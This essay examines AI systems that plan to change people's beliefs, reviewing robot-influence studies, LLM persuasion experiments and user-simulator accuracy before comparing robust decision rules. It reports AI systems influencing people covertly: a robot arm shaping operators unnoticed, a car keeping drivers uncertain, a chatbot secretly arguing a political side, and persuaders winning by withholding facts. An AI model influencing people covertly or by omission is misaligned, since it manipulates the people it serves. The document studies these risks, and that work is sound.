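# Should AI systems that influence people be required to plan robustly against misspecified human models?

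## What does it mean for an AI system to plan against a model of how people change their minds?

Some AI systems influence people by changing what they believe. A tutoring program picks the next exercise based on what it predicts the pupil will conclude from it. A driverless car edges toward a gap so that the driver behind expects it to merge and slows down. Any system that chooses its messages or actions this way is a planner, and its human model is the part that predicts how a person's beliefs and choices will respond.

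Models of people can be wrong, sometimes in ways the planner cannot represent. Economists and control engineers have long studied how to act on a model one distrusts. Their main proposal, robust planning, is to consider how each plan would turn out under the least favourable of a range of models, then choose the plan whose worst result is best. Whether AI systems that influence people should have to plan this way depends first on what these systems are, since many of them differ greatly from the planners in the theory. It also depends on how much they can influence people, and for whose benefit.

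### The planning loop

Suppose a health service runs an app that encourages people to keep taking their blood-pressure tablets. One patient thinks there is a 40% chance that the tablets do any good. The app can send a statistic, a nurse's recorded explanation, or nothing. For each option, its human model predicts what the patient's belief would be afterwards (say 45%, 55% and 38%) and how likely the patient would then be to take the next dose. The app's objective uses those predictions to score each option, subtracting a penalty for the nuisance of a message, and the app chooses the option with the highest score. It then records what the patient does, updates its estimate of the patient's belief, and repeats the process.

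Engineers write this as a Markov decision process, the standard format for choices made in sequence. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The peculiarity of influence is that the person's belief is part of the state. Let x stand for the outward situation and b for the belief. The planner takes an action a, the person responds with some behaviour u, and x and b both change. The human model, m, supplies two of the rules: how probable each u is, given x and b, and what new belief b′ follows from the old one and from what the person has just seen. The change from b to b′ is belief updating. If r is the reward at each step, then a plan π is worth

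J(π, m) = Eₘ[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]

where Eₘ is the average over the futures that m predicts. An ordinary planner picks the π with the highest J. Everything it expects of people comes in through m, and if m is wrong then J is a forecast about somebody who does not exist.

Because b carries over from one step to the next, the system can get more total reward by acting now to shape a belief that will be useful later. This can happen even if the reward doesn't mention changing the patient's mind.

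### A robot arm that taught its operators

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) give an early explicit example from robotics in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. Someone new to a robot arm has a mistaken picture of it, for instance that it has no inertia, and corrects that picture by watching the arm move. To learn from data how people make this correction, the researchers recorded people getting used to an arm and assumed that each movement was roughly the best one given what the person believed at that moment. They then fitted a neural network to the sequence of beliefs that would best explain the movements. They never observed beliefs directly, and they had to simplify the arm's physics and the operator's goals considerably to make the fitting tractable.

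The planner used the fitted network to model how the operator's beliefs change. For teaching, the planner's reward decreased with the squared distance between the operator's beliefs about the arm and the truth, and with how much the robot interfered.

In the in-person study, twelve people supplied the recordings and ten others took the test. Each of the ten used one finger, tracked by a webcam, to steer a seven-axis arm in a diamond between four points on a table, while software made the arm pull to one side. In one condition the arm obeyed the operator's commands. In the other, the teaching condition, it carried out the average of the operator's command and the planner's. Everyone did three runs of about a minute in each condition, with the pull in a different direction for each condition. Tian and colleagues measured how far the operators' commands lay from the best possible ones, and the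 commands were significantly better in the teaching condition (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The operators did not appear to notice, as their ratings of their own performance and of their understanding of the arm showed no significant difference (p = 0.689 and p = 0.299). The study shows that such influence is possible, but its ten participants all came from one campus and had technical backgrounds, so it provides little evidence of how well the influence would work on other people.

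In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object in a tray that was already full, but the robot's sensors had detected another tray with room. The robot's reward was for completing the task with little interference and did not include the person's wishes. The robot still pushed hard at the start, until the person wanted the tray with room, because this saved effort later.

Researchers later studied what happens when the same person meets the same robot repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found that within a dozen encounters people learned to disregard robots whose planners assumed a fixed human response. They concluded that relying on any single human model is "bound to fail". Their planner keeps a distribution over models, including models of how people adapt to it. They tested a simplified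 version on 11 people who repeatedly crossed paths with a drone, and a fuller version on 20 people driving beside a simulated autonomous car. With both versions, people kept giving way over 25 or more encounters, while older methods lost their influence. The drone kept its influence partly by varying unpredictably how close it came before yielding. Planners can also influence people in order to learn about them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot plans a few steps ahead to steer a person into situations where their next move will reveal their goal.

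### Systems with no written-down model

Many systems that influence people have no explicit model of how people change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that were rewarded. If the rewards come from real users, or from programs that imitate users, the system can learn to influence beliefs even though no designer specified how beliefs change. Sagheb and colleagues point to recommender systems that shift their users' preferences, often to the users' detriment. When a system trains on simulated users, the simulator is in effect the human model, and researchers have begun to measure how much simulators differ from real people. If it trains on real users instead, the human model is only implicit in the system's learned behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also use an explicit model, as when Tian and colleagues trained their robot on experience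 generated by their fitted human model.

Language models are a harder case because a chatbot instructed to persuade has no separate component that holds the listener's belief and predicts b′, though something equivalent might still happen inside the network. Psychologists use the term "planning theory of mind" for the skill of using an understanding of someone's beliefs and wishes to work out what to say to change their mind.

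Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game to test for this kind of planning. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models and the speed of their development, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The designers arranged the payoffs so that the target first favours a proposal the persuader does not want, and would favour a different unwanted one if it learned everything. The target switches to the persuader's proposal only if it hears two particular facts and does not hear certain others. The persuader is shown the target's values and knowledge in the "revealed" version, and has to ask about them in the "hidden" version. The target was a program that chose rationally, answered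 questions truthfully and volunteered nothing.

The experiment compared OpenAI's o1-preview with 124 human participants. The model won 78% of the revealed games, while the humans won 22%. In the hidden games, the humans won 29%, significantly more than the model, which did no better than a 10% benchmark for chance.

In the follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3. They first repeated the game with the rational program as the target, then replaced the program with people who role-played assigned values, and then with people who acted on their own values.

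| Target | Version | Games won by o3 | Games won by human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Some of these cells are small (the 94% rests on 18 games), and o3's lead over human persuaders in the two hidden games with human targets is not statistically significant. The jump from 6% to 51% is still striking because o3 asked hardly any more questions. In the hidden games with assigned values, it asked about the target's mind an average of 0.4 times per game and disclosed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the rational program in only 2% of those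 games. Human targets volunteered information, gave way when they had nothing to lose, and may also have responded to rhetoric.

o3 dates from April 2025, and a current model might well pass the hidden test. Its failure may also have had a duller cause, such as weak multi-step planning or a poor fit with a target that offered no conversational help. Neither possibility touches the result that matters for regulation, which is that o3 could persuade people without passing. A rule that tells planners to distrust their human model has an obvious object in Tian's robot. In a chatbot like o3 it is much less clear what the rule would apply to.

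### How far AI now moves people

The best measurements of AI persuasion are of these chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading language models with several classes of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader without being told whether it was human, and rated the proposal again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

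The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. For both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. This fits o3's behavior in the persuasion game, where it said a lot and asked few questions.

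The AI changed behaviour as well as opinion. When people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. Most of the effect faded with time. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants in the donation experiment made a new decision about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect.

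People had been paid to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then divided them at random. For one group, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

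Part of the explanation is that users seldom encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly every user in the covert group to encounter it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. Even after the team added features to steer conversation toward the economy, 40% never did. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to raise it changed their views no more than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it.

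The experiment used one fixed covert instruction for each side of the argument, deliberately restrained and unchanged for eight weeks. The system did not choose its timing or wording by predicting how a particular user's beliefs would respond. The experiment is therefore good evidence about crude covert persuasion, but it does not show what a system that planned in this way could do in the same eight weeks.

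### Whose purpose the influence serves

The same loop can help people or exploit them. Influence is helpful when it moves people toward beliefs and choices that they would judge, if they knew the facts, to serve their own aims. Teaching is the standard example, and Tian's robot arm also qualifies because its reward rose as the operator's understanding of the arm became more accurate. Even so, the robot exaggerated the arm's sideways pull at first, because the distortion corrected the operator's understanding faster than accurate behavior would have.

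*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous car whose planner tracks another driver's belief about whether the car will yield. In its pure influence setting, the planner tries to keep that driver uncertain, because uncertain drivers hang back and let the car merge. Thirty people drove a simulator through 20 merges against each of three versions. The influence version held drivers back as intended, but their median trust in it was 2 on a seven-point scale. Median trust was 5 for a transparent version that gave way, but drivers increasingly took advantage of it. A version that switched between the two scored 3 and got drivers to yield about as well as pure influence did. Calling this influence "harmful" would be too strong, since a road where merging cars always give way is not obviously better. But the influence serves the car's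 goal of merging, and the planner accounts for the driver's interests only through safety and trust.

Definitions of influence in the field tend not to distinguish helping a person from harming them. Sagheb and colleagues count a robot as influencing someone when it changes the person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's reward, which covers both a tutor and a swindler. The persuasion game has a built-in conflict, because a target who heard all nine facts would not choose what the persuader wants, so the persuader wins by leaving facts out.

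This matters for any rule about model error, because the effect of an error depends on the system's goal. A wrong human model makes a tutor teach badly, but it may also make a manipulator fail.

### When the true model is not on the list

Planners are nearly always uncertain about people, and most of that uncertainty is manageable. Suppose the designers of the blood-pressure app allow for two types of patient who differ in responsiveness, meaning how far a given effort moves their beliefs. Each message moves trusting patients 10 percentage points toward the tablets and sceptical patients 2. The app starts at even odds between the two types, sends a message, asks the patient again, and revises the odds by Bayes' rule. As long as every patient is one type or the other, the app will find out which, and until then it can average over the two.

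Misspecification means that none of the models the planner considers is the true one. Suppose the patient dislikes being pushed and moves 5 points away from the tablets with every message, a response known as backfire that neither model allows for. If answers normally scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point fall is about 34 times as probable from a sceptic as from a trusting patient. The app therefore assigns a 97% probability to the patient being a sceptic. Since a sceptic needs five messages to move 10 points, it sends five more, and a patient who began at 40% ends at 10%. Closer monitoring would not correct the error, because Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the models on the list, and each further fall makes "sceptic" more probable relative to "trusting".

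Tian and colleagues describe the problem in their own method, which could fit only human models that assume people act roughly optimally on what they believe. If someone has a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, that assumption fails, and the network will settle on a false account of the person's learning that still reproduces their movements. A robot that plans using that account could influence the person in ways nobody intended. The researchers also fitted a single average model to everyone, which might not describe an unusual learner at all.

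The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot with no explicit human model, because there is no list of models from which the true one could be missing. One can still ask whether the behavior it learned in training suits the person it is talking to, but with no stated assumptions to inspect, answering requires comparing its effects with real people's responses.

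## How wrong are the models of people that AI systems plan with?

Designers who need a human model often start by assuming that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which the blood-pressure app also used to sort its patients into types. Under this rule, a person's odds that a claim is true are multiplied by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a patient who gives the tablets a 40% chance of working has odds of 2 to 3. Evidence that is nine times likelier if the tablets work than if they don't raises the odds to 18 to 3, a belief of about 86%.

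Most people would not end up at 86%. Few conversational systems contain such a formula, because their developers instead use language models to imitate people, which introduces other errors.

### How people depart from Bayes' rule

In most laboratory experiments, people change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. In a 2019 review of 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers, the economist Daniel Benjamin called under-reaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, pointed out that when these experiments gave people a single piece of evidence, it was always fairly strong, at least 1.5 times as likely under one possibility as under the other. Much of the evidence people hear in daily life is weaker.

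They therefore ran the standard experiment with a wider range of evidence. A computer picked one of two decks at random, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and showed the participant one card from it. The participant then said how likely each deck was. The researchers changed the mix of suits so that the card gave anything from almost no evidence to strong evidence about which deck it came from. The 500 participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was.

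Let S be the natural logarithm of the "how many times likelier" number. Bayes' rule moves the logarithm of a person's odds by exactly S. On average, participants moved theirs by about

0.88 × S^0.76

For evidence that is nine times likelier if the tablets work, S is 2.20 and the formula gives 1.60, which is the right response to evidence only five times likelier. The patient who started at 40% ends at 77% instead of 86%. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

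| How many times likelier the evidence is if the tablets work | Bayesian belief, starting from 40% | Average person's belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| 1.25 | 45.5% | 46.9% |
| 1.8 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 9 | 85.7% | 76.8% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 83.5% |

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as moderately strong. They found the same thing when 500 basketball fans predicted the winner of a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets also fit the pattern.

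A planner could not simply adopt this curve as its human model, though. Participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, so a planner that fitted the curve to single messages would overestimate the effect of a long run of them. Whether people under-react or over-react can also depend on the question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people who under-reacted when judging an underlying state over-reacted to the same information when forecasting future outcomes. By analogy, a patient might change their mind too little about whether the tablets work and too much about what next month's reading will be.

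Another common error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how likely something was to begin with. Suppose one drug in ten works for some condition, and a test that is right 80% of the time indicates that a particular drug works. The chance that it does is about 31%, but many people given problems like this answer close to 80%. The size of the error varies a lot with the task. When Augenblick and colleagues varied the starting odds in their card experiment, participants gave those odds 98% of the proper weight, and the neglect that did appear was with the stronger cards.

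The evidence on motivated updating, in which people give more weight to news they like, is less settled. Some experiments find that people respond more to good news about themselves than to bad, while others find no difference or the reverse. Such a bias would matter when a system persuades people about their health or politics, and experiments with playing cards provide little evidence about how people update their beliefs on those subjects.

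These figures are averages, and people differ widely. Nearly everyone in the card experiment moved in the right direction, but for any given card some people over-reacted and others under-reacted. People who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking made larger errors.

### Language models as stand-ins

Developers of conversational systems commonly give a language model a description of a customer and a goal, and have it write the customer's side of the conversation. They can then test or train an assistant on thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone. In 2026, several research groups compared these simulated users with real people.

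Two of the groups studied belief updating itself. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. They asked eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

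Some of that is noise that no model could remove, since a poster may never have read the losing reply. But the models also had strong and opposite biases. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged about 80% of the replies persuasive and GLM-4.7 about 33%, when the true figure was 50%. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the people, so a developer who checked one simulator against another would be too confident in both.

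In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulation to a particular person. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three online comments on each subject, and asked again. Six language models then predicted each person's second answer from their first answer, demographic details and personality scores. On a five-point scale, the models' predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. For five of the six, the errors were not significantly biased in either direction, which is the most encouraging result in these studies for planning with such models.

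This success is limited because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. When the researchers split the results by subject and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled in the total. The models also predicted changes of opinion that were too frequent and too small, whereas real participants mostly kept their opinions and made larger changes when they did move. None of the models accurately predicted which comments people would find convincing, which a planner needs to know to choose between messages. When the models had to generate the starting opinion from demographic and personality data, their predictions failed altogether.

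Other groups studied how simulated users behave in conversation. Several used τ-bench, a test in which an AI customer-service agent handles flight bookings or shop orders for a customer played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines conversational behaviour, the agent's success and the customers' ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

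In these comparisons, simulated users were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators gave names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, where a person might only mention a return. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes got angry, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. In a separate comparison on a later version of τ-bench, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that people averaged 9.2 words per turn and an ordinary simulator 54.6. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) calls the excessive courtesy a "Utopian Tendency" and finds that real users are more direct and emotional, particularly about service failures.

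### Why an easy user makes a planner overconfident

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The researchers call such simulators an "easy mode".

An easy simulated user inflates the predicted value of some plans more than others, so it can change which plan the system chooses as well as spoil the forecast. Suppose the blood-pressure app can either explain at once why the tablets matter or first ask whether the patient has had side effects. If the simulated patient volunteers the side effects, the question looks like a waste of time, so the app drops it. It then gives the standard explanation to a real patient who stopped taking the tablets because of dizziness but never mentioned it. Because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value,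 it is especially likely to pick one whose value the simulator overestimates. Testing with the same simulator won't reveal the mistake.

The simulator can also distort the planner's reward. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated, its overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. A planner that learned from those ratings would overestimate how much it pleased people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with people.

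Simulated people can also be harder to persuade or work with than real people. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 won far more often against people than against the rational program. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions when participants from the United States did τ-bench's shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded about 31% of the time with people. The second result partly reflects how the tasks were selected, since a simulated success rate of zero can only err by being too low. Still, a planner that relied on the simulator would give up on some tasks it could have completed with people.

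These were customer-service tasks, in which people mostly wanted the agent to succeed and nobody was resisting an attempt to change their opinion. If simulators are already too cooperative there, they seem likely to be at least as misleading about people who have a reason to resist. That is an inference, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest it won't hold for every model, since some models were too easily persuaded and others were too stubborn.

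### Where simulators predict people well

Simulators do much better when researchers fit them to records of real users. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, studied people using a conversational search engine. A strong language model asked to play a searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored at least 0.85 whatever instructions they gave the model. After they retrained a small model on real users' messages, the score dropped to 0.45, and people reading whole dialogues could not tell real from simulated ones either.

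This greater realism also made the forecasts more accurate. On turns where real users' queries found few relevant passages, the simulator that was only given instructions overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to be brief reduced the error to 0.087, so long messages explained only part of the error. The retrained simulator's error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

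A simulator that is wrong about individual users may still be useful for comparing systems. Zerhoudi and colleagues had their simulator rank twelve search systems and compared its ranking with one based on judgements from the US standards institute NIST. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.66 on one year's test collection and 0.91 on each of the next two. That agreement came from the part of the simulator that judges whether a passage is relevant, and would have occurred even if the simulated users were unrealistic.

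Better instructions can also help, at least with style. The generated personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* brought the average message down to 11.4 words, close to the human average of 9.2, and overlapped with 79% of the human distribution across 19 features, compared with 56% for the ordinary simulator. But when Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, its index score worsened from 70.9 to 64.6, because some features moved closer to people's while others moved away.

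The successes mostly concern what users type, which a developer can record and copy. Planning to change beliefs requires predicting how a message will affect them, and nobody can record that effect directly. Pohl and colleagues came closest by asking people for their opinions before and after, but their simulators worked only when given people's real starting opinions. A deployed system could ask users for their opinions, but few people want to answer a questionnaire before every conversation.

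### Four kinds of error

The planning mistakes a simulator causes matter more than how closely it resembles people. Making simulated people too polite might not change the plan, while a small error about which message works could reverse it. The mistakes also depend on whether the model is wrong about people's average responsiveness, the variation between them, the direction of their response, or how that response changes over time.

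The simplest error is to misjudge how much people respond on average. Suppose the app is meant to raise a patient's confidence from 40% to 60%, and its model predicts a gain of 10 percentage points per message. It plans two messages. If each message actually adds 5 points, the app stops at 50% as if it had reached its target. If each adds 20, the patient ends at 80%, which is above the target and perhaps higher than the evidence warrants. If the app weighs each message's benefit against its nuisance, overestimating responsiveness can instead make it send messages that do too little good to justify the nuisance. A planner that assumed patients were Bayesian would overestimate the effect of a strong trial result and underestimate the effect of a passing remark. One that used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's judgements would predict that most arguments work, and one that used GLM-4.7's would rule out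 many that do.

A model can also predict people's average response correctly and still mislead, because it ignores variation between them. Suppose every patient in a group has a 45% willingness to take their tablets, and will take them once it is above 50%. If a message raises everyone's willingness by 6 points, all of them take the tablets. If it raises half of the group's by 12 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average is the same but only half take them. A planner that uses only the average will predict that everyone takes the tablets, so it will send everyone the same message and have no reason to prepare an alternative for the patients it fails to persuade.

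Language models are prone to this error because they tend to play much the same user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They compared how often each kind of user behaviour occurred, using a distance that is zero when two groups are identical. For coding, two sets of real users were 0.03 apart, and the best simulators were 0.25 from the real users. For writing, the distances were 0.02 and 0.41, and the best simulator had trained on conversations from the same source. Simulators left out some things that real users do and added others that real users rarely do. Most simulators behaved alike, so swapping one for another would often change little, but combining simulators that differed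 came closer to real users.

Simulators represent some groups of people less accurately than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited nine groups, most with about 40 people, defined by dialect and age in the United States and by country in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users averaged 12 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, 39% of the time against 51%. If a planner relied on that simulator, most of its unexpected failures would affect people it already served worse.

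Getting the direction of a person's response wrong is worse than getting its size wrong, because the planner responds to each failure with more effort and does more harm, as the app did with the patient who disliked being pushed. Outright backfire was rare in the card and basketball experiments, but in those it was clear which way the evidence pointed, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. Developers who test with simulated users that seldom get annoyed have few chances to see backfire.

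A planner can also be wrong about whether a tactic helps or hurts, even if the person never moves away from the planner's goal. Chen and colleagues found that replies were more likely to change people's minds when they used more words that weren't in the original post (the odds rose by about 15% for each step on their scale). For the simulated posters, the odds fell by about 9%. These are correlations in existing arguments, so adding new words to a reply might not make it more persuasive. But a system that tuned its replies on the simulated posters would learn to stay close to what the person had already said, which would probably make it less persuasive with real people.

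People also change as they work out what a system is doing, as they did with the robots in Sagheb and colleagues' study. In the card experiment, practice changed how people updated their beliefs, and their errors shrank over a dozen rounds. A simulator that a developer builds once can't follow such changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues note that it behaves less and less like real users as the systems those users interact with change. Pohl and colleagues describe a related risk in simulations that run for many rounds. Even if the simulated people start with real opinions, small errors at each step add up until their opinions are ones the model can't handle.

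A planner that uses a fixed model of a person will keep using whatever worked first. Suppose a certain appeal moves a patient 10 points the first time and half as much each time after that. Five uses move the patient a little over 19 points, while the planner predicts 50. The planner also has no reason to save the appeal for a day when it would matter more, because in its model using the appeal today doesn't weaken it tomorrow. The loss can also extend beyond the one tactic. Users of Velez and colleagues' covertly persuasive chatbot became less willing to keep using it, and a planner with a fixed human model would not account for that.

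## How does a planner hedge against a wrong model?

Suppose the blood-pressure app has to choose between two ways of approaching a patient. One is a pushy campaign of daily reminders and alarming statistics. The app scores 10 if the campaign persuades the patient, and −20 if the patient turns suspicious and deletes the app. The other is a neutral notice, which scores 5 whatever the patient makes of it. The app's baseline model gives the campaign a 90% chance of persuading and a 10% chance of arousing suspicion, so its expected score is

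0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

and an ordinary planner sends it. If the chance of suspicion is really p, the campaign is worth 10 − 30p, which falls below the notice's 5 once p passes one in six. Developers who tested the app on simulated patients, who seldom get annoyed, have good reason to think 10% is too low but may have no idea by how much.

### Averaging over models

The simplest response is to list several human models, give each a weight w(m) for how probable it seems, and pick the plan with the best average result:

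choose π to maximise Σ w(m) J(π, m)

Suppose the app's 10% is a weighted average from two models. In the first, patients are easygoing and 5% turn suspicious, which makes the campaign worth 8.5. In the second, patients are touchy and 25% turn suspicious, which makes the campaign worth 2.5. With weights of 75% on the first model and 25% on the second, the campaign's average value is 7. It remains the better choice until the weight on the second model passes 58%.

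For a single decision, an app that averages over its models chooses as if it were certain that 10% of patients turn suspicious. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish misspecification from risk, where the planner knows the odds but not the outcome, and from ambiguity, where it doesn't know what weights to give its models. Averaging deals with risk, but it deals with ambiguity only by assuming that the weights are right. It doesn't protect against misspecification, because a model that nobody listed has a weight of zero.

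### The worst case over a fixed set

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald defended a rule for planners who cannot assign weights at all. It judges each plan by its worst result over a set M of models:

choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, m) over all m in M

When the set consists of the easygoing and touchy models, the campaign's worst result is 2.5 and the notice's is 5, so the app sends the notice.

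Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates the rule with an old puzzle about a hiker lost in a forest. The hiker knows that a straight road passes exactly one mile away but has forgotten in which direction. Walking a mile and then following the circle of that radius reaches the road within 1 + 2π, or about 7.28, miles. The best path guarantees reaching it within about 6.40 miles. Many people find that answer satisfying, and it requires no assumption about which directions are more likely.

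Lars Svensson, one of the worst-case rule's critics in economics, complained that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate" the choice. Barlevy replies that people use the rule because they can't put probabilities on the models, and without probabilities nobody can say that the worst one is unlikely. He adds that a plan designed for the worst case usually does well in similar cases.

The first reply holds only if its premise does. A central bank has seen few financial crises, but an app that has sent the same campaign to 50,000 patients can estimate fairly well how many leave within a month. Svensson's complaint seems right for that outcome. Barlevy's reply is stronger for a tactic nobody has tried, or for harm that takes years to appear, such as patients gradually losing trust in medical advice.

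A second complaint is that the set is arbitrary. The hiker's set of possibilities comes from geometry, but somebody has to choose the app's. If the designers allow for anything from 5% to 15% suspicion, the campaign's worst result is 5.5 and the app sends it. If they extend the range to 18%, the worst result is 4.6 and the app sends the notice. The app's choice therefore depends on the edge of the set, where the designers probably know least. Making the set very large doesn't solve this. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that little of value may then be left to say. An app that allowed for any probability of suspicion up to 100% would value the campaign at −20, and would reject it even if success were worth 10,000. Barlevy suggests limiting the set to models that past data cannot easily reject, which the next section examines.

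The rule also gives up good average performance. If the baseline is right, the app loses 2 points per patient by sending the notice, a fairly large loss for protection that gains it 2.5 if the touchy model is right. Hansen and Sargent, who promote robust methods in economics, acknowledge that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

### Minimax regret

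Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought the worst-case rule too pessimistic. In 1951 he proposed judging a plan by how much better the planner could have done. A plan's regret under a model is the gap between its result and the result of the best available plan under that model. The planner then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

choose π to minimise the maximum over m in M of [ best J(π′, m) over all plans π′ − J(π, m) ]

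| | Easygoing model (5% suspicious) | Touchy model (25% suspicious) | Weighted average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 8.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Under minimax regret, the app now sends the campaign because its largest shortfall is smaller. The campaign does 2.5 worse than the notice with touchy patients, while the notice does 3.5 worse than the campaign with easygoing patients. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

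Its weakness is that a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the app can also arrange a phone call from a nurse. The call is worth 1 with easygoing patients, who find it a nuisance, and 8 with touchy patients, who find it reassuring. The campaign's largest regret rises to 5.5, because the call would have been much better for touchy patients. The notice's largest regret stays at 3.5, and the call's is 7.5. Adding the call therefore makes the app switch from the campaign to the notice, even though it doesn't choose the call.

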